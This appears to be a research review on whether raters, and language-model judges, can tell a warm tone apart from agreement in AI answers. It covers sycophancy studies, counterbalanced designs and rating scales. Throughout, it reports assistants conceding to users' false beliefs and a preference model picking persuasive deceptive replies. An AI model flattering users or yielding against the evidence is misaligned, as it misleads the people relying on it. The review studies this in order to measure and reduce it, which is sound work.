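Training a model to use a warmer tone can also change the positions it takes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, compared original models with versions trained to be warm. Both answered the same questions with and without a false suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". Suppose the warm version is wrong on 20% of questions without the suggestion and 35% with it, while the original goes from 15% to 22%. The suggestion then adds 15 percentage points to the warm version's errors and 7 to the original's. Comparing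 these increases separates agreement with the user from general inaccuracy, because questions that a model gets wrong either way don't affect the increase.

An experimenter who tells a chatbot to be warm and lets it write its own replies may therefore get a chatbot that also concedes more. The size of this effect could differ when the warmth comes from a prompt instead of training. The risk is greatest for the combination that matters most here, an assistant that is friendly but disagrees. If its disagreement softens, raters may like it more because it disagrees less, rather than because of its tone.

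Raters can also perceive agreement that isn't there. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 participants talk to a chatbot set to three levels of warmth and three of competence. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warmest chatbot 1.03 points more similar to themselves than the least warm one. People who feel that an assistant is like them may assume that it shares their opinions. However, participants also rated the most competent chatbot 0.77 points more similar to themselves than the least competent one, and competence has little to do with sharing someone's views. The similarity ratings may partly reflect a good overall impression, as may the ratings in Eder and colleagues' study.

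Writing an assistant's arguments in advance limits how much a change in its tone also changes what it argues. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 participants about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and showed them an expert recommendation to set aside money for its risks. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prewritten arguments whether its tone was warm or neutral. The warm replies opened with a greeting and praise such as "Great question", and included emojis. Praising a question doesn't endorse any answer to it, so this separates tone from agreement much better than "You're absolutely right!" would.

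When the arguments were held fixed, a warm tone alone made the assistant less persuasive, and so did tailoring its explanations to the participant's job or hobbies. Combining the two restored some of its persuasiveness. This suggests that friendliness doesn't automatically make people accept a position. But the participants had no opinions about the flood barrier beforehand, and the assistant didn't know what they had decided about the money. So the study can't show how warmth affects people when an assistant rejects something they already believe.

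A warm tone may also create agreement by moving the rater toward the assistant's position. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a warm or a neutral chatbot to help with six factual questions. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. When it was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one, even though they could check its answers elsewhere. If researchers measured opinions only after such a chat, a warm assistant would appear to share its users' views more often, partly because it had changed them. Eder and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for opinions first.

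## Experiments that vary whether the rater is right

Because the lottery player is wrong, the warm answer that agrees with him is false and the warm answer that disagrees with him is true. His choice between them shows only whether he likes agreement more than truth, and matching the tone of the two answers doesn't fix this. To find out how much raters value agreement in itself, researchers need some raters who are right.

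### Separating agreement from truth

Suppose a rater compares two equally warm answers, one that agrees with their belief and one that disagrees. In the terms of the Bradley–Terry formula, let agreement add a to an answer's log-odds of winning, and let truth add t. The log-odds that the agreeing answer wins are then

a + t if the rater is right

a − t if the rater is wrong

If every rater in the experiment is wrong, we can estimate only a − t. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 40% of the time, which is −0.41 in log-odds. Raters may not care about agreement and have a mild liking for truth (a = 0, t = 0.41), or they may like both a great deal (a = 2, t = 2.41). Recruiting more raters who are wrong wouldn't help, because both accounts fit the results exactly. But when the rater is right, the agreeing answer would win 60% of the time on the first account and 99% on the second.

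The solution is counterbalancing, which here means arranging for raters to be right as often as they are wrong. Score each answer +1 or −1 for agreement and +1 or −1 for truth. When raters are always wrong, the two scores have a correlation of −1, so no analysis can separate them. When raters are right half the time, the correlation is 0, and both effects follow from the two win rates:

a = (log-odds when right + log-odds when wrong) / 2

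t = (log-odds when right − log-odds when wrong) / 2

In an invented example, the answer that agrees with the rater wins 85% of the time when the rater is right and 40% when the rater is wrong. In log-odds, those rates are 1.73 and −0.41. The effect of agreement, a, is half their sum, or 0.66, and the effect of truth, t, is half their difference, or 1.07. If truth had no effect, the agreeing answer would win about 66% of the time.

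These raters would pass most tests of honesty, because they choose the correction 60% of the time when they are wrong and give truth more weight than agreement. Researchers who recruited only mistaken raters would probably conclude that people prefer to be corrected. But training an assistant on these raters' choices would still teach it to agree, since agreement makes an answer more likely to be chosen, and training can amplify an effect much smaller than 0.66.

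Splitting comparisons evenly between cases where the rater is right and cases where the rater is wrong is efficient but not essential. If raters were wrong in 90% of comparisons, researchers would need nearly three times as many comparisons to estimate *a* as precisely, assuming each comparison is about equally informative.

The formula also assumes that agreement has the same effect on raters who are right and raters who are wrong. Two win rates are just enough to solve for two unknowns, so they can't also test this assumption. It could easily be false because, for instance, people may hold their true beliefs more firmly than their false ones, and shared attitudes increase liking more when people hold them strongly. Experiments can keep differences in writing quality from distorting a by using factual questions that divide people and showing the same two answers to raters on both sides.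 If the true answer is better written, it then gains with both groups, which inflates t but cancels out of a.

Researchers then have to ask raters what they believe before showing them anything. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people use a slider to say how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. The slider could not be set to 50%, so everyone had to take a side. Participants then read an AI response and moved the slider again. A surprising number moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. The study measured changes in belief rather than preferences between answers, but misreadings would be a problem for preference studies too. A rater who misreads an answer can't reward it for agreeing, so the effect of agreement would look smaller than it is.

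### Two paragraphs about a misconception

The best-known experiment on raters and false beliefs is the misconception study by Sharma and colleagues, in which every claim was supposed to be false. They collected 266 misconceptions, roughly half from the truthfulness test TruthfulQA and a podcast about dubious health advice. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The researchers sorted the list into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each claim being true. The levels range from "Vaccines are dangerous" at the easiest to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" at the hardest.

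In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of reply. The short corrections were single sentences, such as "I don't think that's right." The helpful corrections explained the mistake in a paragraph. For the sycophantic replies, the researchers told a model to deceive people with a convincing paragraph, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. They also used the preference model's scores to choose the short correction from three they had written by hand, but they don't describe selecting the helpful corrections this way.

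The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. Much of that figure may come from length and detail, because the sycophantic reply was a polished paragraph and the short correction was a sentence that gave no reasons. In the fairer comparison, with helpful corrections, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

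Five crowdworkers then judged each pair of sycophantic and helpful replies, making 1,330 comparisons in total. They were given minimal instructions, saw the prompt and both replies, and said which reply was better. They tended to choose the helpful reply, which corrected the misconception, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Some of that decline may not be the raters' fault. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the claims they treated as misconceptions could be true. Because they sorted the claims by how plausible Claude 2 rated them, any true ones would tend to end up at the hard levels. One of the hardest claims is that human diets are worse than in the past because of processed and junk food, which is at least arguable. A worker who sided with the user on that claim would count as having accepted a false one.

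The researchers also tested how well the preference model could steer a dishonest assistant towards the truth. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 replies from the assistant, which was instructed to deceive, and kept the one the preference model scored highest. They compared this with an imaginary "oracle" that always picks a truthful reply if there is one. At the hardest level, the oracle's choice was sycophantic for about 25% of misconceptions, and the preference model's for about 75%. A truthful reply was therefore available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, but the preference model chose a sycophantic one in roughly two thirds of those cases. The truthful replies may have been poorly written, though, because the assistant produced them by accident when it was instructed to deceive.

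The study measures whether people can tell a true paragraph from a persuasive false one without looking anything up. They often can't when the subject is difficult, which matters for training because many labels come from people working under the same conditions. The study doesn't measure how much people like being agreed with, because the crowdworkers were third-party raters.

The study would have been much more informative if each worker had first said whether they believed the claim. Since all the claims were false, workers who believed them would have been wrong and the others right. The sycophantic reply would have agreed with the first group and the correction with the second. Comparing how the two groups chose between the same two paragraphs would have given an estimate of a.

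### Advisers who agree more often than they are right

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) ran an experiment in which raters were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, though the advisers were not AI assistants. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. The program adjusted the difficulty until each person was right about 70% of the time. After each judgment, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion in a recorded voice, and the participant could then revise the answer.

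The researchers set each adviser to agree with the participant at different rates depending on whether the participant was right. They expected a participant to be right in seven of ten encounters with an adviser.

| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right (out of 7) | Agrees when participant is wrong (out of 3) | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate, agrees often | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
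| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 5.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

An adviser is correct when they agree with a participant who is right or disagree with one who is wrong. The accurate adviser who agrees less is therefore correct 8 times out of 10 (5.5 + 2.5). All four advisers used the same two phrasings, "I think it was on the left" and "It was on the left, I think" (or the same with "right"), so no adviser's wording was friendlier than another's.

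Half of the 46 participants never learned whether their individual answers were right. They gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and agreement accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in those ratings. Accuracy had no detectable effect. The other half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. For them, accuracy mattered most, accounting for about 20% of the variation, but agreement still accounted for about 6%.

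Trusting someone because they agree with you is often sensible. If you are right 70% of the time, an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with you on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung deliberately broke this link between agreement and accuracy by making some advisers share the participant's mistakes, and participants without feedback had little chance of noticing. A sycophantic assistant also breaks the link by repeating the user's mistakes.

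The agreement effect that remained with feedback is harder to justify, since participants could have worked out who was accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that supports their views. Participants may also have lost track of four advisers over hundreds of trials. The effect of agreement was 18% without feedback and 6% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so we can't conclude that feedback reduced the effect.

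The experiment was small, and few people feel strongly about which box has more dots. The researchers asked participants how likeable each adviser was but combined the questionnaire answers into a single trust score, so the results don't show whether participants found the agreeing advisers nicer or only more reliable.

### Assistants that agree with everything

Two experiments with real chatbots, often relevant to arguments about accuracy and approval, seem to contradict each other. Both changed several features at once.

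Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted an assistant and then gave a final answer. They had to use the assistant on the first question but could skip it on the other two. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and half used a version instructed never to contradict the user. Of those with standard ChatGPT, 94% consulted the assistant and followed it on all three questions, compared with 58% of those with the agreeing version.

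People who want the right answer to a quiz question evidently have limited patience for an assistant that repeats their guess. However, the agreeing version was also less accurate, and its instructions called for praise and a "positive, enthusiastic tone". Carro acknowledges that the exaggerated agreement makes it hard to tell whether people objected to the tone or the substance. The 58% may also overstate how much people trusted the agreeing version, because following an assistant that always agrees with you means keeping your own answer.

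To test whether people distrusted the agreement or the errors, Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among those who used the agreeing version, self-reported trust fell significantly for people who learned the answers (p = 0.0016) but not for the rest (p = 0.26). But the two groups behaved similarly. Sixteen people who never learned the answers followed the agreeing assistant throughout, compared with 13 of those who learned them, which is too small a difference to mean much in groups of about 25. Although nobody had pointed out a mistake to them, 15 of those 16 said afterwards that the assistant's responses were not reliable or accurate, most of them because it kept agreeing with them.

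Carro's participants gave their own answers first, and some of them must have guessed correctly. Both assistants should have agreed with those people and differed mainly in tone. For people who guessed wrongly, the assistants would also have differed in agreement and accuracy. Comparing the two groups could have shown how much of the distrust came from the enthusiastic tone, but the published results combine them. The study also excluded 70 people, some because the agreeing assistant gave an accurate answer by mistake, so the two groups may not be fully comparable.

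Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found what looks like the opposite. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with three personas and a baseline that had no special instructions. The "objective" persona put accuracy and independent judgment first while staying respectful, the soft-sycophantic one was supportive and criticised gently, and the hard-sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective persona ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft-sycophantic persona 44.7% and the hard-sycophantic one 8.7%. Without that pressure, all four did about equally well on a general-knowledge test, so they differed in how readily they gave way rather than in what they knew.

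In the first of two user studies, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the objective persona lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona, and it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Respect is the study's closest measure of perceived warmth, and the 0.8-point gap is large given that the objective persona had instructions not to be harsh.

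The "gap" in the title compares results from two different tasks, though. The accuracy results come from factual questions that the participants never saw, while the participants rated the personas on policy questions that have no agreed answer. Nobody in the study preferred a false answer to a true one. The personas differed in tone as well as in agreement, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the objective persona did it.

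The ratings of the other three personas are more informative. The hard-sycophantic persona was far more agreeable than the baseline on most of the benchmarks, but people did not rate it significantly higher on respect, satisfaction or trust. Similarly, Yu and Rau's participants found replies warmer with more validation only up to a moderate level. If the baseline was already about as agreeable as people like, a test that only made an assistant more sycophantic would not detect a preference for agreement, even in people who have one.

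That makes the conflict with Carro less puzzling. Carro compared an ordinary assistant with an extremely agreeable one, on questions where a wrong answer was useless. In the later study, raters gave low ratings to an assistant less agreeable than the ordinary one, on questions where nobody could be proved wrong.

### When the agreeing answer seems true

Counterbalancing separates agreement from truth, but not from what the rater thinks is true. A rater who cares only about truth and never changes her mind would pick the agreeing answer every time, whether she is right or wrong, because it is the one she believes. She would get a very large a and a t of zero, just like a rater who cares only about being agreed with. In practice, t reflects the truth only to the extent that the answers convey it to the rater, and sincere belief counts towards a. The 0.66 in the invented example could therefore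 come entirely from honest error.

Researchers could tell raters the truth before they choose and explain it well enough to convince them, or they could pay raters for choosing the true answer. The two methods should affect different raters.

| Why the rater chooses the agreeing answer | After learning the truth | When paid to choose the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| It seems true | Effect of agreement should disappear | Effect should remain |
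| Agreement is pleasant | Some effect may remain | Effect should shrink |
| It seems kinder | Some effect may remain | Effect should shrink |

A lottery player who sincerely thinks his numbers are due has no reason to change his choice for money, since he already expects to be paid. But a player who suspects they are not due, and enjoys hearing that they are, would expect to lose the payment by choosing the answer he enjoys. If payment changed the win rates in the invented example from 85% and 40% to 80% and 25%, the effect of agreement would fall from 0.66 to 0.14, which would suggest that most of it had not come from sincere belief. However, payment may also make people read more carefully, which would correct some honest errors too.

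Some people won't believe the truth when they are told it, so researchers should measure beliefs again afterwards, as Wu and colleagues did. Others may feel that they are now supposed to choose the correct answer, even if they would rather have heard something else. Asking which answer they would rather receive, or how kind each one seems, would put less pressure on them than asking which is better. Researchers also need those questions to distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because neither method does that.

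People do not seem to want more sycophancy when they have money at stake, although nobody has shown that the money is the reason. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them with real payoffs. Seven of the 30, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, for most decisions, talked to one of two chatbots. Of the considerations the chatbots raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning with the ordinary chatbot and 77% with the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less likely to choose it again when that choice could affect a later conversation, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10).

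*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with a different result. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% of 500 participants most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Participants were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely to pick it than the other assistants as the one that gave the most useful advice. This resembles Ren and Schaumberg's finding that speakers think people who agree with them have listened better.

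The two experiments differ in more than payment. The first compared an ordinary chatbot that already tended to side with the user with one that did so more strongly, and Conlon and Schwardmann caution that their result doesn't mean people dislike sycophancy as such. The second included an assistant that challenged the user, and asked about companionship rather than decisions. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would have to give the same pairs of answers to paid and unpaid raters, some of whom were right and some wrong.

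## Whether warmth and agreement can be scored separately

A rater can prefer an answer for several reasons at once, so researchers could ask for more than one score. The lottery player could score each answer once for how friendly its wording is and once for whether it agrees with him. Developers could then reward friendliness without rewarding agreement. This works only if he can give a high friendliness score to the answer that disagrees with him.

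### What separate scales have to show

Two scales have discriminant validity if they measure different things in practice as well as in name. People must be able to score high on one and low on the other, so researchers usually look for a correlation well below 1.

For AI answers, the correlation between warmth and agreement scores can mislead. In the earlier invented example, 80% of warm answers and 40% of neutral ones agree with the user. If half of the answers are warm, even raters who judged both features perfectly would produce scores with a correlation of 0.41, because warm answers agree more often. Careless rating lowers the correlation. If only 60% of the variation in each set of scores reflects real differences, two scales that measure exactly the same thing will have a correlation of 0.6. A more direct test, suggested earlier, is to keep the warm wording, change only the position,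 and see whether the warmth score changes.

A warmth score may well move with agreement, because overall impressions colour ratings of particular traits, which psychologists call the halo effect. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two video interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent and was warm and friendly in one interview but cold and distant in the other. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. They didn't realise his manner had influenced them, and some thought his accent and mannerisms had affected how much they liked him, rather than the other way round.

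Those students answered a separate question for each attribute, but one judgment still influenced another. With AI answers, agreement would influence ratings of warmth, as may have happened when Eder and colleagues' participants rated assistants on a warmth scale.

### Three parts of sycophancy

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of sycophancy people tell apart. The researchers listed nine possible components from research papers and dictionary definitions, then wrote 30 statements for raters to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. In the first study, 291 people each read a conversation about stress between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The two statements about disagreement were uninformative because the chatbots hardly ever disagreed. The researchers dropped the statements about sincerity because they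 fitted poorly with the rest.

For the second study, they used chatbots that had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Another 291 people rated these conversations, and the researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. They ended up with eight statements in three groups:

| Facet | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed, or questioned assumptions |
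| Obsequiousness | Whether it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, or tried to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage |

A third study, with 295 people and different conversations, confirmed that three facets fitted the ratings better than one.

Excitement is the closest of the three to a warm tone, and raters kept it fairly separate from agreement. The two correlated at 0.26 in the second study and 0.37 in the third. Agreement and obsequiousness were more strongly correlated, at 0.61 and 0.49 in the same studies. These figures partly reflect how the chatbots behaved, since the same instructions that made a chatbot agree also made it flatter users.

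The overall score is the average of all eight statements, so enthusiasm still counts against an assistant. An assistant that contradicts the user and never flatters would score 2.0 if it were thoroughly enthusiastic and 1.0 if it showed no enthusiasm. Rehani and colleagues suspect that excitement is the facet least necessary for sycophancy. Anyone who wants to reward friendly disagreement should use the three facet scores separately.

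Participants also rated statements about the chatbot's empathy, such as that it showed genuine concern for the user's well-being. Perceived empathy correlated with uncritical agreement at 0.34 in both studies, and with excitement at 0.45, but not significantly with obsequiousness. Rehani and colleagues see a problem for designers, because the qualities that make an assistant seem understanding may also make it sycophantic.

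The agreeing chatbots may have written more sympathetically, or raters may have taken agreement as a sign of empathy when the wording was no kinder. A general halo effect, where a good impression raises every rating, is less likely, because uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02) or with the perceived quality of the information. The link is fairly specific to judgments like empathy. But the correlation of 0.34 is smaller than the 0.41 that perfect raters would produce in the invented example, so it could arise without raters confusing agreement with empathy.

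All the participants were third-party raters. Rehani and colleagues point out that sycophancy may be harder to see when you receive it yourself, because agreement with a view you find sensible looks like good judgment. Recipients might therefore find it harder to separate warmth from agreement than these raters did.

### Can language models keep the scores apart?

In their fourth study, Rehani and colleagues had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. The models' scores separated the agreeing chatbots from the challenging ones even more sharply than people's scores had, and the researchers concluded that automated raters can do the work of human ones. However, the two groups of raters differed in the gaps shown below. Each figure is the average score for the agreeing chatbots minus the average for the challenging ones.

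| Raters | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People, second study | 1.76 | 1.65 | 0.42 |
| People, third study | 1.19 | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | 2.55 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Claude | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.21 |
| Gemini | 2.24 | 1.97 | 1.85 |

People rated the agreeing chatbots as only slightly more excited than the others. The models rated them as much more excited, by nearly as much as they rated them more agreeable. This looks like a halo effect, where the rating of one trait influences the rating of another, and the instruction to rate the chatbot's sycophancy on every statement may have encouraged it. The people read only a small selection of the conversations, but that probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference. A developer who used these models' excitement scores to measure friendly tone would mostly be measuring agreement.

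Conlon and Schwardmann also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, give each conversation in their decision experiment two separate scores from 1 to 9, one for how far the chatbot agreed with the participant and one for how flattering or critical it was. The ordinary chatbot leaned towards agreement and flattery in all 30 tasks, and instructions to be more sycophantic raised both scores in every task. But the two scores could still differ. In its first replies to standard opening messages, the chatbot flattered the user in 29 tasks but agreed in only 26, so in at least three it was flattering without clearly agreeing.

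The same instructions raised both agreement and flattery, so these averages can't show how closely the two ratings follow each other when only one quality changes. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the model's ratings with those of human research assistants and found high correlations for each quality, which is good evidence that the model and the humans were judging similar things. To show that the ratings also distinguish the two qualities (discriminant validity), the model's flattery scores should match the humans' flattery scores better than they match the humans' agreement scores. Otherwise, both the model and the humans could be rating general pleasantness instead of two separate qualities.

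### Rules that separate sympathy from yielding

Raters may do better with precise rules than with words like "warm" and "agreeable". Pulipaka and colleagues built FIGS around ten such rules. They illustrate the rules with a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects the delay was deliberate, and wants help drafting a complaint.

Seven rules cover sycophancy. The assistant should judge the suspicion on the evidence, regardless of the user's seniority or wishes. It should keep its position if the user merely insists, but change it if the user produces new evidence, such as a message in which the colleague admits to the delay. It should also apply the same standard to evidence on both sides, keep praise and blame in proportion, recommend only what the evidence justifies, and state its conclusion where the user will find it.

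The other three rules cover what Pulipaka and colleagues call calibrated validation. The assistant should acknowledge the team lead's frustration, describe it accurately, and let the team lead decide whether to send the complaint. Calling the team lead "traumatized" would break the accuracy rule. So these rules measure whether an answer responds to the person, which is narrower than whether it feels warm. An assistant can satisfy them without agreeing that the delay was deliberate.

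FIGS has 500 scenarios in which a simulated user talks to an assistant for ten turns. A language model then scores each conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 on both scales. It gets separate instructions for each scale, which should make one score less likely to influence the other than asking for all the scores at once. To judge validation, the model applies a "strip test", in which it disregards the reply's warm words and checks whether the rest is still addressed to someone who shared their feelings.

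Human raters found the rules hard to apply exactly. Three trained annotators scored a validation set, and any two gave the same score 53–55% of the time. They were within one point of each other 91.9% of the time for sycophancy (yielding) and 95.3% for validation (sympathy), but two people choosing at random from the four scores would be within one point 62.5% of the time. A statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily was about 0.60 for sycophancy and 0.61 for validation, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the annotators judged the two about equally consistently. They agreed least on the rule about describing the user's experience accurately.

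In the tests of eight assistants, the two kinds of failure rarely occurred together. With ordinary instructions, 43.7% of conversations failed on sycophancy alone, 4.3% on validation alone and 2.0% on both. If the failures were unrelated, about 2.9% would fail on both.

Pulipaka and colleagues also ran a test similar to the lottery comparison. For 50 requests for advice, a model wrote two replies with the same sympathetic opening and the same reasoning. One ended with the conclusion the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. The FIGS judge flagged none of the well-supported replies for sycophancy and 96% of the endorsements. The emotional validation score from *ELEPHANT*, which treats sympathy as a sign of sycophancy, flagged 100% of the well-supported replies and 96% of the endorsements, so it did not distinguish between them.

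This is strong evidence that a measure of sycophancy can be unaffected by warmth. The question about raters is whether a measure of warmth can be unaffected by agreement, and answering it would require warmth scores for the pair as well. The endorsements also contained extra praise, such as calling the user "an incredible parent", so raters wouldn't necessarily be wrong to score them as warmer.

FIGS shows that written answers can combine firmness with warmth. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. With instructions that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, sycophancy failures were 24.9% and validation failures were 0.9%. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own rules, so the result may not carry over to other tests.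 The people who would receive such answers also did not rate how kind they were.

### The dispute over warm training

The choice of measure also matters in a disagreement about whether warmth makes models less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions asked for caring language, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an inclusive "we", but required every factual detail to stay the same. Models trained this way made more factual errors and became more sycophantic. According to Rehani and colleagues, the effect on sycophancy was stronger when users expressed vulnerability.

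In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that the training conversations could have caused much of the decline. The conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They differ from the short factual questions in the tests, so training on them might make a model worse at those questions, whatever the tone of the conversations. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained three small models on the original ShareGPT answers and separate copies on warm rewrites of the same answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a general-knowledge test and a test of common misconceptions.

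| Test and model | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 7 points across the six rows with the original tone and about 6 with the warm one, so warmth explains little of the loss on these tests. Llama and Qwen3 lost another four points on TriviaQA with warm answers, but with 500 questions a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also overstate the damage from ordinary conversations in the earlier study, because Shi and colleagues used 15,870 conversations and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used 1,617.

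The evidence on sycophancy is much weaker. Shi and colleagues gave the models 900 questions on which they could side with the user or not, and before training the three models sided with the user 96.3%, 93.6% and 95.7% of the time. Models that already agree almost always can't become much more sycophantic, so this test could hardly have detected the effect that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported. Their study also measured something different, the extra mistakes a model makes when the user suggests a wrong answer.

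Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that making a model warmer can make it worse in other ways. Instructions alone can't change what a model has learned, yet telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instructions had mixed effects on Llama, raising its score in mathematics and halving it in medical reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs, and it sided with users slightly more often. This result is only a hint, since it comes from one training run of one model, but rewarding empathy directly is closer to how a preference model would reward warmth than training a model to imitate warm answers.

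Matching tone to the task worked better. A smaller training dataset used a firm tone for questions that invite sycophancy and a warm tone for emotional support. Llama trained on this dataset avoided siding with the user 9.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% when every answer in the same dataset was warm. Qwen3 also improved, from 6.4% to 7.9%, while DeepSeek scored the same either way. The firm answers may have differed in what they conceded as well as in how they sounded, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

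### Which warmth score?

Researchers who make claims about warm models need a way to confirm that the models are warm. Shi and colleagues tested several automatic measures on pairs of answers to the same question, where one answer was more empathetic than the other. People had rated each answer from 1 to 5. Their standards differed widely, but they usually agreed about which answer in a pair was more empathetic, so the researchers compared the measures with these rankings.

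GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judges, matched the human ranking in 78% and 80% of pairs. Four measures the researchers trained for the purpose matched it in 70% to 78%. An existing measure called SocioT Warmth matched it in only 31%, well below chance, so it must have systematically favoured the less empathetic answer. Length could be part of the reason, since Shi and colleagues found that existing measures respond to length, and some of their pairs compared an empathetic answer with a short neutral one.

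A measure this unreliable can reverse the conclusion about whether the less sycophantic version of a model is also the colder one. On SocioT Warmth, Qwen3 scored as warmer after training that matched tone to the task than after training on only warm answers. On five of the six other measures, the version trained on only warm answers scored highest. On five of the six, the version trained to match tone to the task also scored as less empathetic than Qwen3 did before training.

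Even the better measures have passed only half of the test for discriminant validity. The paired answers had similar content, and for factual questions the model wrote both from the correct answer, so the results show that the measures can detect empathy when an answer's position stays the same. Pairs like the two warm lottery answers would show whether the scores also rise when only the position changes.

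## A design that varies tone, agreement and correctness together

Researchers could use pairs like the two warm lottery answers to test human raters as well as automated scores. Showing the pairs to raters who had already stated their beliefs, some correct and some incorrect, would directly test whether agreement makes an answer seem kinder. No preprint since mid-2024 seems to report an experiment that varies tone, agreement and correctness together, though an older study or one in a psychology journal may have done so.

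Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, came closest to this design. Their 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They then heard a supposed AI recommendation that confirmed or contradicted their choice, in either a lifelike voice or a flat, synthetic one, with the same words in both. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after a contradiction and 1.2% after a confirmation, and the voice made no detectable difference. But the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, and participants rated each voice's warmth only once, from a sample at the end. We therefore can't tell whether the same voice sounded warmer when it agreed.

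Other experiments vary two of the three features. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues crossed tone with correctness but didn't ask what people believed beforehand. Eder and colleagues asked, but used debate motions that had no correct answer.

### Eight conditions from four answers

The study would begin with about 40 factual claims that people disagree about, such as that a lottery number can be "due". Raters would say whether they think each claim is true, with no neutral option, and how sure they are. They would return a few days later, so that they feel less bound to defend their answers. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues list firm prior commitment among the conditions that strengthen confirmation bias.

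Each claim needs only four answers, a warm one and a neutral one for each position. A warm answer saying the numbers are due agrees with a player who believes they are and disagrees with a player who doesn't. Once raters on both sides have read all four answers, the researchers have every combination of tone, agreement, and true or false belief.

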